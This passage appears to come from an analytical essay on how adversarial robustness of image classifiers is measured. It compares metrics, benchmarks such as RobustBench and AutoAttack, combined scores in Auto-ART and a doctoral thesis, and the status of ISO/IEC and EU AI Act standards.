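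An operator who tunes a threshold on clean data can therefore estimate how many ordinary inputs will need review and how often the remaining answers will be wrong. To measure how the threshold performs under attack, the operator has to keep it fixed, search for attacks that cause confident errors, and count both the wrong decisions that get through and the correct ones sent to review. The test has to be repeated after a model update, because between the two versions of Jev, 57 targets that had been safe became reachable, even though clean accuracy rose and 107 other targets became safe.

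## Why the literature has not settled on one metric

The two tests of Jev 1.13 gave different rates of wrong confident decisions partly because they counted different kinds of wrong answer. Researchers could remove differences like this by agreeing on a procedure. Other differences would remain, because people measure robustness for different reasons and disagree about how bad each kind of failure is.

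### Different purposes and different costs

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for measuring robustness, which are to defend a system against attackers, to find its worst-case behavior, and to compare machines with people. Each calls for a different test. The operator of a phishing detector needs to know how many malicious pages get through when attackers use simple methods such as cropping or blurring a logo. The operator would learn little about that from the detector's accuracy against tiny pixel changes made by someone with full access to the model.

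A car maker worried about rare combinations of glare and dirt may have no attacker in mind, and Carlini and colleagues remark that real attackers may have little financial motive to make cars misread road signs. The car maker still benefits from a worst-case measure, such as certified accuracy, because a system that withstands every change within a limit also withstands accidental changes within that limit.

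Comparing networks with people requires human error rates on the same altered inputs. Networks that beat people on ordinary inputs can fall to random guessing under attack, which suggests that they classify differently from people. But people also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they see them only briefly, so the size of the gap depends on viewing time.

People with the same purpose can still disagree about abstention. In the two-class example, whether a margin is worthwhile depends on the cost of an abstention relative to a wrong answer, which experiments on the classifier can't determine. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, Meyers (2025) describes a defence that answered only when its confidence was above a threshold. It had the best accuracy of the defences tested because the calculation left out the inputs it declined. It did worse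 than no defence on errors per second, the thesis's other main measure.

Two evaluators who agree on the purpose of the measurement and on how to weigh lost accuracy can still get different results if they choose different attacks, values of ε or norms. Changing only the attack lowered one defended classifier's robust accuracy from 32.32% to 0.71%. Changing ε can reverse the ranking of two classifiers if their curves of robust accuracy against ε cross. The norm is harder to standardise, because a real attacker doesn't have to keep to one.

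### Robustness to more than one kind of change

Training against one kind of change often gives little protection against others. For example, Stutz and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ changes, and it was confidently wrong far more often under ℓ2 changes.

*Auto-ART* reports a similar weakness in ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, all built to resist ℓ∞ changes. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several norms than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. (The paper's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but the gap in its results is 11.2.) All four networks that the paper profiles in detail were least robust under ℓ1.

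The size of these drops depends on the tolerance chosen for each norm. A smaller ℓ1 tolerance would have produced a smaller drop, but no ℓ1 tolerance is equivalent to the ℓ∞ tolerance of 8/255. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ1 size of about 96, and the largest ℓ1 tolerance in *Auto-ART* is 10, which rules that change out. The same ℓ1 tolerance lets an attacker move ten values from their minimum to their maximum, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, so neither limit is stricter in every case.

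Under the usual rules, failing against a norm that a defence's claim doesn't cover doesn't refute the defence. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues regard an attack with ℓ∞ changes as useful research but not as a break. This keeps claims testable, but a defence can meet its claim and still be of little use against an attacker who makes a different kind of change.

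Several researchers have proposed scores that cover many kinds of change to the input. According to *Auto-ART*, the 2023 benchmark MultiRobustBench tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these 180 combinations, the networks did worse than random guessing, even where their average performance had improved. That result depends heavily on the strongest settings included, because any useful classifier fails once the input is changed enough.

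Whether a score uses the average or the worst case can matter as much as the tests themselves. These three invented classifiers have the following robust accuracies:

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 70% | 65% | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| Classifier B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Classifier C | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

A ranks first on the average, which doesn't show that an attacker using ℓ1 changes succeeds against A on 85% of inputs. Ranking by the worst case puts B first, which makes sense if attackers can choose the norm. But it also puts C above A, because it doesn't count A's large lead under the other two norms.

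An average also depends on what the evaluator includes. Counting the ℓ∞ result twice would raise A's average to 55% and leave B's at 40%. Adding an attack can't raise a worst-case score but can lower it, so scores from papers that use different lists of attacks still aren't comparable.

A classifier's score under its worst norm can still overstate its robustness, because perturbations under different norms, like the different attacks in AutoAttack, may fool it on different inputs. *Auto-ART* takes the minimum score over norms, so its networks may do worse than its figures suggest against an attacker who can choose a different norm for each input.

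The same paper defines a competitiveness ratio, which is the mean robust accuracy across norms divided by the accuracy under the best norm. It also reports how much accuracy varies across attacks and tolerances. Classifier A has a ratio of 0.71, while C has a perfect ratio of 1 and, in this table, no variation. Both figures measure how even a classifier's robustness is, so C does well on them even though its robustness is uniformly poor.

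### A shared benchmark for images

Researchers who test image classifiers under one norm at a time have largely converged on robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed ε. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard tool of RobustBench. Bunzel calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) says it has made results much easier to reproduce and compare.

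Researchers who prefer another test still check it against AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures robustness with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), then repeats the comparison with AutoAttack. The conclusions were the same for nearly all the training methods and network designs compared. In two cases, robustness improved under the paper's own test but not under AutoAttack, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

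This convergence removes much of the technical disagreement, but only for the kinds of change the benchmark covers. *Beyond Accuracy* also mentions the criticisms that AutoAttack alters pictures enough to make the changes easy to detect and that its results are sensitive to image resolution. The criticism about detection is weaker than it sounds, because a detector that recognises AutoAttack's pictures may fail once an attacker designs changes to avoid it, as happened to several of the detectors Tramèr examined.

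Developers can also tune their models to a fixed test. Risse and colleagues found that two robustness curves bend right at the training tolerance, which may be a sign of this. Stronger attacks can also make old scores look too high. *Auto-ART* cites an attack, Margin Decomposition, that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. That count doesn't show by how much, and AutoAttack agreed closely with Scionis and colleagues' batteries under ℓ∞, which suggests that many of the leaderboard's figures for that norm are sound.

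*FastAT Benchmark*, which compares fast methods of adversarial training, objects that RobustBench entries differ in network design, training budget and use of synthetic images, so a higher score doesn't show that the training method is better. The paper also cites evidence that training on very large synthetic datasets can inflate robustness estimates. Even within RobustBench's narrow scope, one ranking doesn't suit every reader, because people choosing a training method need to know where a network's robustness came from, while those choosing a finished network may not care.

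### Do common metrics predict real attacks?

Meyers objects more broadly that common robustness metrics are "poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance". The evidence comes from a 2023 paper Meyers wrote with Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth, which the thesis reprints. They applied eight attacks to networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using 100 test images per trial. The defences included adding noise, reducing colour depth, rounding the network's scores and declining to answer when confidence was low.

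No defence helped against every attack. Some attacks, including one that pastes the same patch onto every picture, still worked against most of the defences. Changing the settings of an attack or a defence could also change the result considerably.

These results are good evidence that a classifier's score against one attack poorly predicts its score against another. They don't establish the claim about real attacks, because every attack took place in the laboratory and the paper has no data on incidents. The attacks also ran for only ten iterations, and the charted results leave out adversarial retraining, although the paper describes it. *Auto-ART* lists field studies of attacks on deployed systems among the methods missing from the work it reviewed. Without such studies, nobody can say how well any of the usual metrics predicts real losses.

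The thesis proposes a different measure, the failure rate, which is the number of errors divided by the time taken. It does so because safety standards for machinery require failures to be extremely rare, and confirming that rarity with ordinary accuracy tests would require huge datasets. For example, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in ten million fails would take about 30 million tests without an error.

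Dividing by time doesn't solve this problem. A hundred tests without an error are still compatible with a failure probability of 3%, however long they took. The rate also depends on the computer. Fifty errors in 10 seconds is 5 per second, but the same answers on a machine half as fast give 2.5. Meyers and the other two researchers themselves found that the small improvements in failure rate came mainly from defences taking longer, not from better accuracy.

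One study treats the failure rate under attack as an upper bound on the real-world rate, but acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist, in which case it isn't a bound. Every network tested missed the safety thresholds by orders of magnitude. That may be a fair warning against using these networks where lives are at stake, but thresholds that every network misses can't help anyone choose between two defences.

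### What official texts ask for

None of the official texts discussed here that are in force sets a metric or a pass mark for adversarial robustness. In NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends on the application. They also write that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes published results "routinely incomparable". RobustBench has succeeded as a benchmark for image classifiers, but the taxonomy also covers attacks on training data and many systems that don't classify images.

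Vassilev and colleagues advise measuring several properties together and plotting them against each other. A defence is on the Pareto front if no other option improves one property without making another worse. They say that in most cases no point on that front is mathematically best, so organisations have to decide what to prioritise. They also want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

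Researchers who use a Pareto plot don't have to weight the measures, but they still have to choose which ones to plot. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the network trained for probabilistic robustness did slightly worse than the ordinary one on both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, so it is a bad choice if only those two measures are plotted. It becomes a reasonable choice if the plot also includes the share of inputs that withstand at least 99% of random changes, where it leads by about nine points.

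The ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), surveys existing methods and their metrics. Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove properties of a network. Part 3 will do the same for statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, but the ISO/IEC catalogue still lists Part 3 as under development. Parts 2 and 3 cover how to assess robustness, and their stated scope doesn't include a level that a network must reach.

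Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to *Auto-ART*, the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples but doesn't specify how to test for them. The Act leaves that to European standards. Authorities presume that a company following these standards meets the legal requirements they cover, which is known as a presumption of conformity. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the European Commission's request for these standards.

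The relevant standards aren't finished. In 2025 the European standards bodies decided to speed up their work, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. A Luxembourg fact sheet, Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, lists the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, as published, but the trustworthiness series, EN 18229, as still under development. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment in May.

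Even the division of the trustworthiness series into parts seems unsettled. DIN, the German standards body, titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, but the abstract is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as "Transparency". In August 2026, DIN opened a separate project for a Part 4 on accuracy. The final standards could still specify a metric or a pass mark.

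If regulators require a robustness test, naming the metric won't be enough. Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on ready-made attack software without checking it, especially for regulation. Versions of the same attack can differ greatly in strength, so a company could pass or fail depending on which package it installed. A usable legal test would have to specify the norm, the tolerance and a validated attack, and would need updating as attacks improve.

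### What combined scores must assume

Some researchers have tried to combine several measures into one figure. The Security Score in *Auto-ART* is

$$S = 0.4\,A + 0.4\,(1 - \bar{s}) + 0.2\,C$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $\bar{s}$ is the average success rate of the attacks and $C$ is the share of inputs with certified robustness. The weights settle by assumption the questions that divide researchers. If success rates cover all inputs, equal weights on the first two terms amount to assuming that attackers alter half of the inputs.

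In the TRADES results on CIFAR-10, increasing the weight on robustness from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 6.0 points. The Security Score, calculated without its certified term, rises slightly, from 0.527 to 0.529. But the network trained with the higher weight gives more right answers overall only if attackers alter more than about 47% of inputs, and few operators face that many attacks.

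The average success rate is calculated as if an attacker were equally likely to use each attack on the list. If a strong attack succeeds on 50% of inputs, adding a random-noise test that succeeds on 2% lowers the average to 26% and raises the score by almost 0.1, although the classifier is no safer. Averaging conflicts with the paper's argument for reporting the worst case.

The certified term depends on what current methods can prove, so a network may lose up to 0.2 because it is hard to analyse. The score also has no term for abstention. If abstentions don't count as successful attacks, a program that never answers scores 0.400, slightly more than the 0.398 scored by an undefended network with 99.5% clean accuracy that fails under every attack.

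*Auto-ART* also screens networks for hidden gradients before running the compute-heavy attacks, and reports a detection rate of 92%. That figure is weak evidence, because its main threshold was chosen to detect at least 92% of 12 known cases, and the reported rate also comes from 12 known cases. The main check flags a network when its average gradient size is above 0.1, so a network whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, like one that Croce and Hein found, would pass. Two further checks, on black-box attacks and on sensitivity to noise, might still catch it.

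The paper's pass-mark example has a similar problem. The paper sets the mark at 40% and presents the worst-case test as exposing a weakness in a network with 70.69% robust accuracy under ℓ∞. But the reported drop of 23.5 points leaves the network at 47.2%, which is still above the mark.

Meyers combines robustness and training time in a score called the training rate and survival heuristic. It compares the time needed to train a network with the time the network survives attack, and is meant to reject designs that take far longer to train than to fool. This is useful to someone budgeting for a defence. But two equally robust networks get different scores if one took longer to train, even though training time makes no difference to an attacker.

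An operator who knows how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of error does can calculate an expected loss from clean accuracy, the failure rate under attack and the two abstention rates. A combined score with fixed weights can replace that calculation only when the weights match the operator's situation, and an operator given only that score can't recover the separate figures to check.
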